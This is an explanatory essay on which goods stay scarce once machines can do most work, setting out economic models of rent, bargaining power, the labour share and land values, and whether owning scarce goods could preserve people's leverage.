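# Which Goods Stay Scarce After Broad Automation, and Whether Owning Them Keeps Humans in a Position to Bargain

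## What does it mean for a good to be scarce, and for its owner to have bargaining power?

Broad automation means that machines can do nearly all economically useful work, including building more machines. No economy has reached it, but economists study it as a limiting case because it separates the goods that machines could make in almost any quantity from those they could not. Competition would push the prices of the first group, which includes cars, medicines, software and legal advice, down towards the cost of materials and energy. The second group includes seafront in a given bay, first place in a race, and the hours in a particular teacher's day. The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that scarcity will survive advanced AI but change in kind, and that any forecast about such an economy should begin with what becomes scarce.

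Most households live mainly on wages. Employers who need workers must offer terms they will accept, which gives even people without property some bargaining power with the wealthy. If machines took over the work, these households would need another income, and one hope is that they could get it by owning goods that stay scarce. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much such goods would be worth and whether owning them would preserve any of the bargaining power that workers have had.

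### Why supply fails to respond

A scarce good is one whose supply cannot expand, or expands only slowly, when its price rises. Plenty of expensive things fail this definition. If the price of wheat doubles, farmers plant more, and after a harvest or two much of the increase has gone. The price of a scarce good can stay high because little or no new supply arrives to bring it down. There are four main reasons for that:

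- Nature fixes the supply of land. Builders can add floors and engineers can fill in a harbour, but nobody can make another plot at the same distance from the same station.
- First place is scarce by definition. However rich a society becomes, only one household in a hundred can be in the richest hundredth. Economists call such things positional goods: people value them for how their own holding compares with other people's.
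- Law fixes the number of votes and licences. A city council could print more taxi licences tomorrow at almost no cost, so this scarcity lasts exactly as long as the political will behind it.
- Power plants are slow to build. A high price for electricity does call forth new plants, but only after years of permits and construction, and the owners of existing plants do well in the meantime.

Real assets often combine these causes of scarcity. A building plot in central London is expensive partly because of geography and partly because of planning rules. Separating the causes is still useful because automation affects each one differently. Robots might greatly shorten the time needed to build a power plant, but they can't change the number of first places in a ranking, and whoever makes the law decides how many licences there are.

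### Rent and satiation

Rent is the income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to bring it into use. If a plot costs its owner 100 a year in fencing and drainage and a tenant pays 1,000 for it, 900 is rent. If tenants then offer 2,000, the rent more than doubles to 1,900, though the owner has done nothing extra. People who live mainly on such income are called rentiers.

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), illustrated scarcity with an imaginary meteor shower. A few thousand stones harder than diamonds fall in one place, and no search can find any more. Their owners earn a large surplus, which depends only on industry's demand for the stones and how many there are, because no amount of spending can produce another. If the stones are instead scattered over public ground, people search until the expected find is worth only what the search costs, and the stones'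 value settles around that cost. If the stones are brittle and there is an inexhaustible supply nearby, their price stays close to the cost of fetching another, and an owner earns no more than ordinary interest. Power plants fall between these extremes. They earn what Marshall called quasi-rent, which is income that behaves like rent until supply catches up.

Substitutes limit rent even when supply is completely fixed. Marshall noted that as long as some of the stones do work that steel tools could do equally well, a stone cannot be worth much more than the tools that would replace it. He also showed that a tax on brittle, replaceable stones falls on the users, because suppliers stop bringing stones that are unprofitable. A tax on permanent stones falls wholly on the owners, who have no way to respond. A government can therefore tax a pure rent heavily without reducing the supply, so people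 who plan to live on rents could lose much of their income to taxes.

Rent also depends on continued demand. Marshall's one universal law of desire was that the more of a thing a person has, the less they want more of it, though the decline may be slow or fast. Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds almost nothing to a person's wellbeing. How soon people reach it with machine-made goods matters because they can then spend more of their money on scarce goods and bid up the price.

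### Bargaining and the outside option

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side loses something if you refuse. Measuring that loss requires knowing each side's outside option, what it gets if the two reach no agreement.

Suppose a firm and a worker together produce 100. Their outside options, what each would get alone, are 20 for the firm and 10 for the worker. Agreement therefore creates a surplus of 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. If they split it equally, each gets their outside option plus 35, so the worker gets 45 and the firm 55. If the worker refused, the firm would lose 35.

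Now a machine comes on the market that would let the firm make 85 without the worker. The surplus shrinks to 100 − 85 − 10 = 5, the worker gets 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, and the firm gets 87.5. The worker is as skilled as before and the pair still produce 100, but the firm now loses only 2.5 if the worker refuses the deal. The worker's pay falls even if the firm never buys the machine, because the firm could buy it. Leduc and Liu (2024) include this mechanism in a model of the business cycle, where the threat of automation weakens workers in wage talks and so makes wages move less.

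The equal split of the surplus is an assumption, and economists have a well-known rival to it. Under the "outside option principle", which Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, sets out, an outside option matters only when it beats what its holder would get from the bargain anyway. It works as a floor. If neither side earns anything while they are still haggling, the starting point is 50 each, and the firm's alternative of 20 is irrelevant because no sensible firm would take it. Both rules can be run on the same example as the machine improves:

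| Firm's income without the worker | Worker's pay if they split the surplus | Worker's pay if outside options are floors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 |
| 85 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |

The two columns reach the same end result, but pay falls differently along the way. When the partners split the surplus, every improvement in the machine lowers the worker's pay. When outside options are floors, the machine can get much better without affecting pay, but after that each further gain lowers the wage by the full amount of the gain. Talamàs points to some evidence for floors, including laboratory experiments and a finding that wages barely react to sharp increases in unemployment benefit. If actual wages work this way, steady pay is weak evidence that workers' position is safe.

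The order of moves matters too. CORE Econ's *People in conflict over possible benefits*, part of an economics textbook, describes a smelting firm called Bunker and a worker who can produce 220 between them. Elsewhere Bunker would get 60 and the worker 50. In a companion unit, *Changing the rules*, Bunker makes a single offer that the worker can only accept or reject, so it offers 51 and keeps 169. If the worker's alternative improves to 80, through training, say, or cleaner employers in the next town, Bunker has to offer 81. A worker who faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the outside option and almost nothing else. (CORE Econ calls any payoff above the outside option a rent, a wider use of the word than Marshall's.)

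### Four tests of leverage

The sociologist Richard Emerson put the same logic in more general terms in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. That dependence rises with how much the other party wants what the first controls, and falls as that thing becomes available elsewhere. Power is therefore a property of the relation between two parties rather than of either one alone, and wealth that gives its owner a lot of power over one party may give them none over another.

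Marshall used a plasterers' strike to explain when a group that withholds one input can force its price up sharply. Builders must have no good substitute for plastering at a moderate price, and buyers must be reluctant to go without houses. It helps the plasterers if their work is a small part of the total cost, because a 50% rise in their wages then barely raises the price of a house. It also helps if the bricklayers and employers have no good alternatives and will accept less. Substitution limits how far the price can rise, since people can use less plaster or hire outsiders who do the work tolerably well.

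These ideas suggest four tests of whether a scarce good gives its owners leverage. The tests are a working tool rather than an established theory.

1. Others need it.
2. It has no close substitute.
3. Its owners can withhold it together.
4. They can keep it against seizure.

The conditions that a good be needed and lack substitutes come directly from Emerson and Marshall. Joint withholding is necessary for leverage but not for rent. Marshall observed that his stones would earn the same scarcity rent whether they were held by many competing producers or by a single authority that did not restrict their use. Scattered owners can therefore collect rent without coordinating, but no one of them can threaten anybody, because withholding one stone out of several thousand would have almost no effect.

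Wage data suggest that organisation affects workers' bargaining power. CORE Econ's *Sharing the economic benefits* reports that US wages were 10–20% higher in households with union members than in households without them, though part of the gap may reflect who joins unions. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) estimates that workers at the average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of the marginal euro they generate, and that exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany with weaker unions.

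An owner's bargaining power depends partly on security against seizure, which is easy to overlook where courts work well. Land, shares and licences stay with their owners because a state enforces their claims, and it can stop. Labour is harder to seize because workers can slow down, hide a skill or leave if the authorities demand too much. Rulers have still seized it through slavery and serfdom, but they needed overseers and soldiers to do so, and therefore depended on other people's labour.

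A good can pass some of the tests and fail others. A taxi licence may be valuable, but the council that issued it can cancel it. A champion's title is perfectly scarce, but hardly anyone needs the champion's cooperation in daily life.

Income can therefore rise while influence falls, as the worked example shows. If the worker who now earns 12.5 is given land that pays 40 a year whether or not they work, their income is 52.5, more than the 45 they earned before the machine arrived. But their refusal to work still costs the firm only 2.5, down from 35 before the machine. The worker may have leverage over whoever needs the land, but that is a separate relation, and the four tests have to be applied to it separately.

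The simple model leaves out ways that wealth can add to bargaining power. Savings help people sit through a long strike, and money buys lawyers and lobbyists. Still, the distinction between wealth and bargaining power is central to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could slowly lose influence as economies, cultures and states stop depending on them. In one of the paper's scenarios, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power while their relative economic influence declines. The same distinction applies to rentier states, which live on resource income and have less need of their people's work.

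For most people in modern economies, labour has met all four tests well enough to give them an income and some influence. Can owning scarce goods do the same once machines do the work?

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The usual measure of labour's bargaining power is the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. The rest is the capital share, which includes income from land. Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at around 60% for over a century. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level*, 2026). Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share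 of national income falls to a new low*, judged that labour's bargaining position had worsened markedly within about five years. A different measure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, with profits at a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

AI can't explain all of the decline, which began two decades before current systems existed. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas cited research by the economist Atkinson that finds no decline when the accounting rules are held constant.

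Other statistics don't suggest broad automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, an unremarkable rate. Imas said that employment among people of prime working age was at its highest level apart from the 2000 peak. In the same interview, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, argued that in one sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even for computers and electronics, capital accounts for only about half of the value once the work of the people who made the machines is counted. Trammell expects that at least some goods will come to be made with no human work anywhere in their supply chains, and that their buyers won't miss it.

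## Do scarce goods take a larger share of spending when everything else gets cheap?

A good can stay scarce and still become a negligible part of the economy. For its owners' income to grow as fast as the economy, buyers have to keep spending a large share of their money on it. Economists have studied this most closely for human labour, which is scarce because the population limits the number of workers, while the number of machines can keep growing. In the standard models of full automation, labour's share of income falls to zero. That prediction depends on what people would buy once machine-made goods were cheap, and so does the income from land, old paintings or anything else in fixed supply.

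### Why the standard models take the labour share to zero

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a clear version of the result under two assumptions. The first is that engineers learn how to do every kind of useful work with computers, which is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is that the supply of computing power then grows without limit.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, so if the amount of this work stays fixed while output grows, its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is desirable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it, and its price does not rise without limit. Restrepo suggests examples such as crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

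Computers eventually take on all the essential, or bottleneck, work. If only people did one of these tasks, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its value would rise until firms found it worth automating. From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that hiring them saves. People may remain the only ones doing supplementary work, but the cost of the computing power needed to replace them still caps their pay, because firms would automate the work if they charged more.

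Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and reproducing each worker's output takes 10 units of computing power. Together the workers are worth 1,000 units. If the economy also has 1,000 units of computing power, labour earns half of all income. With 9,000 units it earns 10%, and with 99,000 it earns 1%, though nobody's pay has gone down. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. At the higher brain estimate, ten billion people would together perform only 10²⁸ operations a second. This limit is distant, however, as Restrepo's figure for existing computers is 10²¹, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains.

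A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines some workers leaving to set up a zone without AGI, where they could produce what they produced before. In an efficient economy, they must therefore contribute at least that much by staying. The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the people in the zone would have to outbid the machine economy for it, and wages alone could fall. Restrepo's argument then guarantees only that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources rises, so a worker who owns no land could end up worse off.

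Other models also show that the labour share can fall without pay falling. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect of more AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, which measures how readily employers switch between them when relative costs change. More AI lowers the labour share whenever this elasticity is above 1, but lowers the wage only when it is above about 3. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. High pay for musicians and nurses would therefore be little guide to how labour as a whole was faring.

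Some workers would also do very well for a while. In Restrepo's model, people whose essential tasks computers cannot yet do earn a premium for their scarcity until the last of those tasks is automated. Their pay adjusts gradually if computing power is the limiting factor, but drops at once if computing power is already plentiful when a new algorithm arrives.

The assumption most open to challenge is that computing power can substitute for a human touch. Restrepo grants that a therapist's empathy may be hard to replace but argues that an AI system with enough computing power could make up for it, for example by knowing the patient perfectly, never tiring and being available at any hour. But if buyers insist on a person, no amount of computing power can reproduce the service, and the cap on wages disappears.

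### How a scarce good can come to dominate spending

Trammell starts from such buyers in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. Suppose people consume an amount K of machine-made goods and an amount L of human-made goods, meaning goods that buyers value partly because a person made or provided them. Their wellbeing is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

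These are not the tastes of people obsessed with human company. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and human-made goods at most 1. Now fix L at 1, since the number of people does not grow, and let K increase. In a competitive market, relative prices match marginal utilities, the wellbeing that one more unit of each good adds. That is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−1, or about 0.37, for human-made ones. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the division of spending:

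| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of a unit of K, in units of L | Total spending on K, in units of L | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 99% |

At first, spending on machine-made goods rises with their quantity, K, and the share spent on human-made goods falls. Once K passes 1, the price of machine-made goods falls faster than their quantity rises. Going from 5 to 10 doubles the quantity but cuts the price by a factor of nearly 150. Human-made goods come to take up most of people's budgets because people have had their fill of everything else, even though they like human-made goods no more than before. The dividing line between a rising and a falling human share is the case where each doubling of quantity exactly halves the value of one more unit,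 which keeps spending shares constant.

The same tastes make human-made goods a luxury. In Trammell's example, where K is 5 and the average budget is 1, anyone with less than about 0.38 to spend buys only machine-made goods. As a person's budget grows without limit, the share spent on human-made goods approaches five-sixths.

Growth models tend to leave this out because most have a single "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, labour can keep its share only if building machines also requires people. Trammell points out that human work could disappear from the making of machines and still limit what people can consume, because a concert would still need musicians. Many models also assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way, which rules out luxuries.

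### When rents rise and when they fall

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out what this kind of satiation would mean for a good like land. People in Song's model want a good that machines make, a good in fixed supply, and a basic resource that they can either use directly or feed into the machines. The total stock of the basic resource is M, and its price is 1. People put a weight of β on the fixed good and γ on using the resource directly. Song assumes logarithmic tastes for these two, so that each doubling of either adds the same amount of wellbeing. People then always divide their money between them in the ratio β to γ. Whatever part of M does not go into the machines is left for direct use, which gives an exact rule:

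rent on the fixed good = (β/γ) × (M − spending on automated goods).

If β = γ, M = 100 and people spend 60 on automated goods, the rent is 40. If automation makes those goods so cheap that people spend only 20 on them, the rent doubles to 80. Since owners spend the rent too, total spending is M plus the rent, and the land's share rises from 40 out of 140 (29%) to 80 out of 180 (44%). That share can't go above 50% in this example, even if automated goods become free, because people still want the basic resource.

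When a good gets cheaper, total spending on it can fall or rise. Suppose the price of automated goods halves, starting from the same spending of 60. If people respond by buying 60% more, they spend 48 and the rent rises from 40 to 52. If they buy two and a half times as much, they spend 75 and the rent falls to 25. Landowners receive less in that case because the cheaper machine-made goods draw money away from land.

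In Song's test, which case applies depends on curvature, the percentage by which the value of one more unit of the automated good falls when its quantity rises by 1%. Rents rise with automation if the curvature is above 1, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and fall if it is below 1. (In Trammell's example the curvature equals K, which is why the results in the table change direction at K = 1.) Song also simulated an economy in which each household has 10 units of the basic resource. Better machines lowered the price of the fixed good by 3.7 when the curvature was 0.6, left it unchanged at 1, and raised it by 7.1 at 1.8.

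The rule for total rent assumes that everyone has the same β and γ, and the curvature test also assumes that households have identical wealth and tastes. Song further assumes competitive sellers, a single fixed good, no new construction and no buying for status. A monopolist who kept the price of automated goods high as costs fell would prevent the money from reaching landowners. The assumption of logarithmic tastes matters even more, because it means people never give up the fixed good for something similar. The model therefore leaves out Marshall's point that substitutes limit rent, and probably overstates what the owner of any one scarce thing could charge.

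Song also works out who gets the fixed good once people's consumption of automated goods has settled. When β = γ, a household's share of the fixed good is the average of its share of all other purchasing power and its share of the fixed asset. A household with no land but average other purchasing power therefore uses half as much land as the average household, and further automation does not close that gap. If landowners are poor in everything else, dividing the land equally would make access to it less equal.

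### New products and the limits of satiation

Trammell doubts that the bounded-utility example describes the long run, because it assumes a fixed ceiling of 10 on what machine-made goods can do for people, and inventors keep raising that ceiling. Suppose the wellbeing from machine-made goods is N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the ceiling. With N = 10, K = 10 and L = 1, human-made goods take 9% of spending. If machine output then rises tenfold and the ceiling stays at 10, their share rises to 99%. If new products also raise the ceiling tenfold, it falls to 1%. The share stays at 9% if the ceiling roughly triples, so the ceiling can grow more slowly than output without human-made goods taking a larger share, but their share rises if the ceiling grows by less than that.

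Trammell illustrates the argument with Mongolia in the year 1000. Economists there could have predicted that singers would end up with nearly all spending, because people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, while a song would take as much singing as ever. A thousand years later, the share of spending on things other than songs is still close to 100%, because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, all of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up 1.1% of GDP, and the wages paid in it make up less than 0.6%.

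The Mongolian case shows that forecasting from a fixed list of goods is risky. It is weaker evidence about labour as a whole, because for most of that millennium human workers also made the new products, so money that did not go to singers went largely to other people.

Coca-Cola is a closer parallel to a scarce good facing competition. Its original drink had more than 50% of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% now, although Americans drink far more soda per person. The company can also limit supply to the most profitable level. Trammell notes that this puts it in a better position than workers, who would need one union covering every industry to do the same. Coke lost share because rival firms invented many different drinks and sold each in limited quantities, well short of the point where buyers had had enough, rather than producing endless amounts of one alternative. If Coke had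 become very expensive, rivals would have had even more reason to develop substitutes.

That should worry the owners of other scarce goods too. Trammell counts land among the things people have learned to replace, since farmers now need much less of it to grow the same amount of food. But Trammell allows that human identity might be harder to replace than a brand. People spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and perhaps no amount of research spending could produce entertainment they would prefer to the best human players. Experiments on human-made goods can partly show how widely buyers share that attitude.

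Even if people did tire of machine-made goods, human work would have to share the gains with other things in fixed supply. Trammell's examples include natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths and patented products. Contest goods such as weapons and legal services could also hold their value, since each buyer wants more than its rivals have. If four other goods in the example were as limited and as well liked as human work, human work would get about 20% of spending at K = 10 instead of 99%. Scarce goods as a group could still take a large share of spending, so this objection mainly weakens the case that *labour* in particular would benefit.

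Human-made goods face a further difficulty because people need time to enjoy them. Most people would turn down a dull film even if the ticket were free. Trammell argues that people could likewise turn down human performances, lessons and car rides if the machine-made alternatives became good enough. The number of human drivers would still be limited, but passengers who preferred a driverless taxi would not take the human one at any price. Land seems less exposed to this problem because living in a house with a good view takes no time away from anything else.

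The answer also depends on the tastes of the wealthy, because spending follows wealth. In the interview with Patel, Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than everyone else and eventually own most of the wealth, so the economy would mostly produce what they wanted. Imas replied that if most people were satiated, the returns on capital would be lower, so the rich would have less reason to invest and would consume more. Both effects are plausible, but a few people with unlimited ambitions might be enough to make Trammell right. Trammell's essay gives the example of a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible and would always have a use for another machine.

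### What past productivity gains did to spending

Services that are hard to automate, such as teaching and nursing, tend to become more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere, and spending can shift towards them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Suppose 100 workers can each build one car or teach one course of lessons a year, and customers always want one course with each car. Half the workers build cars and half teach. If productivity in the car plants rises tenfold, about 9 workers build cars and 91 teach. Schools have to pay teachers what they could earn building cars, even though each still teaches only one course a year. A course therefore costs as much as ten cars, and lessons take 91% of spending instead of 50%.

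The result depends on customers being unwilling to replace lessons with cars. If they always spent half their money on each, the shares would not change. Growth theorists apply similar reasoning to AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which the tasks left to people improve slowly and hold back growth in everything else.

Unlike Trammell's mechanism, Baumol's depends on workers having other job options. Teachers' pay rises in the example because they could work in the car plant instead. Broad automation would remove that option, and the price of a lesson would then depend entirely on how much people would pay for a human teacher. Machines could also learn to teach. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the Baumol effect shifts spending back towards human tasks when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But machines take over new tasks fast enough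 to outweigh this effect, and the capital share still approaches 100%.

About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2% are today, even though Americans eat at least as much as they did. Cheaper food explains only part of this shift. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used household data from the United States and India, among other sources, to separate the effect of changing prices from the effect of rising incomes. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that they estimate income effects explain more than 75% of the shift between sectors. In their model, the income effect does not fade as countries get richer, so there is no obvious point at which people stop moving their spending towards services.

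Imas concludes that the labour share may well fall, but that rich people's demand for human-made goods should keep it well above zero. Trammell thinks this demand will slow the fall but probably won't stop it, so much of their disagreement is about where the decline ends.

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) provides the best direct evidence. It combines surveys of what American households buy with data on how much labour goes into each product, including its whole supply chain. Richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. In the paper's 2018 version, labour's share of what households buy was 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. Hubmer's supplement shows that the pattern holds after adjusting for imports and firms' profit margins, and does not depend on any single sector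 such as housing or health care. But it almost vanishes in a comparison of just manufacturing and services, so broad statistics on the growth of services are a poor guide to the demand for labour.

Rising incomes should therefore have raised the labour share, yet it fell. Hubmer used a model to divide the change into its causes, in percentage points:

| Cause | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
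|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replacing labour with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Richer households buying more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Buyers switching to products that got relatively cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total change in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

The income effect offset automation for three decades. It added about the same amount per year in both periods, but the loss from firms replacing labour nearly tripled, from about 0.11 points a year to 0.32. The price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods fell by around 3% a year before 1982 and around 6% a year afterwards. If AI speeds up that fall again, an income effect of the historical size would not be large enough to offset the loss from automation.

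Hubmer's results don't support the idea that scarce goods have been taking a larger share of spending, either. Labour's share of income fell most in products that use a lot of equipment, and the fall had no clear relation to how much a product relies on buildings. This suggests that the income labour lost went to the owners of equipment, which firms can manufacture in large numbers.

The income effect doesn't show that buyers want a person to be involved, because Hubmer measured only how much labour a product requires. Wealthy families may spend heavily on universities because good teaching has needed people so far, and some of them might switch to a machine that taught just as well. Trammell also disputes Hubmer's conclusion that capital readily replaces labour as capital gets cheaper. Trammell thinks that more capital would have lowered the capital share if nobody had found new uses for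 it, and that much of the rising income of capital owners rewards the inventors and entrepreneurs who found those uses. If so, the labour share would fall faster once machines could do the inventing.

### Which measurements would decide between the views

Imas told Patel that economists lack the data a forecast would need on demand elasticities, which measure how much more people buy when a price falls or their income rises. Song's rule suggests starting with total spending on automated goods, because their price alone is a poor guide to rents. When that price halves, people have money left over for scarce goods if they buy less than twice as much, but rents on scarce goods should fall if they buy more than that.

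When goods became cheaper in the past, some took a smaller share of spending and others took a larger one. Food took a smaller share of income. Oil production grew a thousandfold and oil's share of the economy rose, because people who had used it only for lamps began to use it for cars, jet engines and plastics. The number of transistors has grown even more, but Patel cited a finding by the economist Charles Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has declined. Rents for AI chips have recently gone up, so that pattern may be changing. A year or two of data would not be enough to answer the question, because people need time to find new uses for something cheap, as they did with oil.

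Researchers need a different measurement for human work. Imas proposes asking people what they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with one task left to a person, such as a doctor who delivers the diagnosis. Researchers could then see whether the premium for the person takes a larger share of people's budgets as they get richer. If it does, even when the machine is just as good at the task, Trammell's bounded-utility example would look much more realistic. If the premium shrinks as people get used to the machine, Hubmer's income effect probably reflects the limits of past technology.

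If people kept spending more on automated goods even when the range on offer stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against rising rents. Signs of satiation would be weaker evidence for rising rents, because new products could make spending rise again, and surveys can't measure demand for products that don't exist yet.

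## Does broad automation make land more valuable?

Song's model includes only the land people want to live on and enjoy. People also need land to produce things, from wheat to electricity, and automation can push the two kinds of demand in opposite directions. Once households have enough of the goods that farms and factories make, they have more money left for a house by the sea, but the farms and factories need less land. Economists began arguing about the demand for land in production two centuries ago.

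### Ricardo's rent and George's prediction

David Ricardo (1817), in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, defined rent as payment for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". In his example, three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent on it. Once a growing population needs the second grade, a farmer does equally well working that land for free or paying 10 quarters to rent the best land, so the best land rents for 10. When the third grade comes into use, the best land earns 20 and the second 10. The rent on any plot is the difference between its yield and the yield of the worst land in use.

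Better farming can lower rents. Suppose a farmer makes four equal investments on the same land, which yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain. The total is 340, and the rent is the amount by which the first three yields exceed the last, or 30 + 20 + 10 = 60. A new manure then adds 25 to each yield. If people still want only about 340 quarters, the farmer can drop the least productive investment, because the other three now yield 345. The rent falls to 20 + 10 = 30. Ricardo expected it to recover only after cheaper food had led to a larger population.

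The American writer Henry George (1879), in *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty*, argued that labour-saving inventions increase demand for land, because people use the labour they save on one thing to get more of another, and producing anything takes land. His example was Louis XIV, who could eat no more than a peasant but needed hundreds of thousands of acres to supply his servants, horses and dogs. Every labour-saving invention would therefore push production onto poorer land and raise the rent on better land. George allowed that workers and owners of capital would share the gain if there was enough land only slightly worse than what was already in use.

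George then extended the argument to full automation. Landowners could get everything they wanted from the earth without help, so neither workers nor owners of capital could insist on a share, and "rent would take everything". Anyone without land would live on the landowners' charity or by amusing them. According to a 2021 book review on Astral Codex Ten, George's "land" covered all natural materials, forces and opportunities, which the reviewer takes to include radio spectrum and satellite orbits. A mine or a sunny desert would also count.

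### A thousandfold increase in workers

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let output be A·N^0.7·T^0.3, where A is the level of technology, N is the number of workers, both human and robot, and T is the fixed amount of land. A robot does exactly the same work as a person. Under competition, each worker earns what one extra worker would add to output, so workers as a group earn 70% of income and landowners earn 30%.

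If N grows a thousandfold and A does not change, output and total rent rise by a factor of 1000^0.7, or about 126. The wage changes by a factor of 1000^−0.3, which leaves it at about an eighth of its old level. Better technology can make up for that:

| Workers (N) | Technology (A) | Wage | Total rent | Land that one wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.126 | 126 | 1/1,000 |
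| 1,000 | 7.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.6 | 12,600 | 1/1,000 |

To keep wages level, technology (A) has to improve about eightfold while the number of workers (N) grows a thousandfold. That is a 23% improvement each time the number of workers doubles, or 23% a year if the robot population doubled every year.

The last column does not depend on technology, because A raises wages and rents in the same proportion. In the bottom row, a worker can buy nearly thirteen times as much food and clothing as before but can rent only a thousandth as much ground. This need not mean homelessness, because builders can stack flats, but a high wage would no longer buy much space.

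A household with an average holding of land initially earns 0.7 from work and 0.3 from land. After the thousandfold increase, with no change in technology, it earns about 0.09 from work and 38 from land, while a landless household earns only the 0.09. Robot owners receive nearly all of the 70% of income that goes to workers, but they have to pay to build and run the robots. If anyone can copy a robot, competition should leave its owner with little more than an ordinary return.

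The exponent of 0.3 on land is probably too high for a modern economy. With an exponent of 0.05, the same thousandfold increase would lower the wage by only 29%, and technology would have to improve by about 41% to make up for it. Fixed land is therefore a modest threat to wages unless it becomes a more important bottleneck than it is now, which could happen if the machine economy grew so large that it ran short of physical space.

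### How wages could fall below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch, 2025), Barnett adds capital to the same kind of model. If land is fixed, doubling both labour and capital still produces less than twice the output, so wages fall unless technology improves fast enough. Barnett argues that this describes most of history before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than farming improved. Wages rose afterwards because innovation overtook population growth.

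Barnett thinks AI could either raise or lower wages at first. The supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would be a huge undertaking. AI workers could therefore multiply much faster than the railways and factories they need, in which case wages would fall sharply. But AI workers could also build infrastructure and do research, which Barnett thinks could plausibly raise wages for many years.

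The long-run case for falling wages is that technology cannot improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows to almost nothing, adding workers to the same land lowers wages.

When all workers are human, this process has a grim lower limit. If wages fall below what people need to live, the population shrinks and wages recover. But owners gain from adding AI workers as long as each one produces more than it costs to run, which could be far less than a person needs. Suppose the wage starts at ten times human subsistence and an AI worker's upkeep is a tenth of subsistence. In the example above, with technology fixed, the wage reaches subsistence when the number of workers has grown about 2,150-fold. Owners would keep adding AI workers until the number had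 grown about 4.6 million-fold.

Barnett accepts the common reply that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least bad relative to machines, but points out that this guarantees only that they can gain from trade. The wage could still be too low to buy food. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The 20-year figure seems to depend mainly on how quickly factories and infrastructure can keep up, since technology is unlikely to reach its physical limits by then. The fixed supply of land matters more for the 100-year figure.

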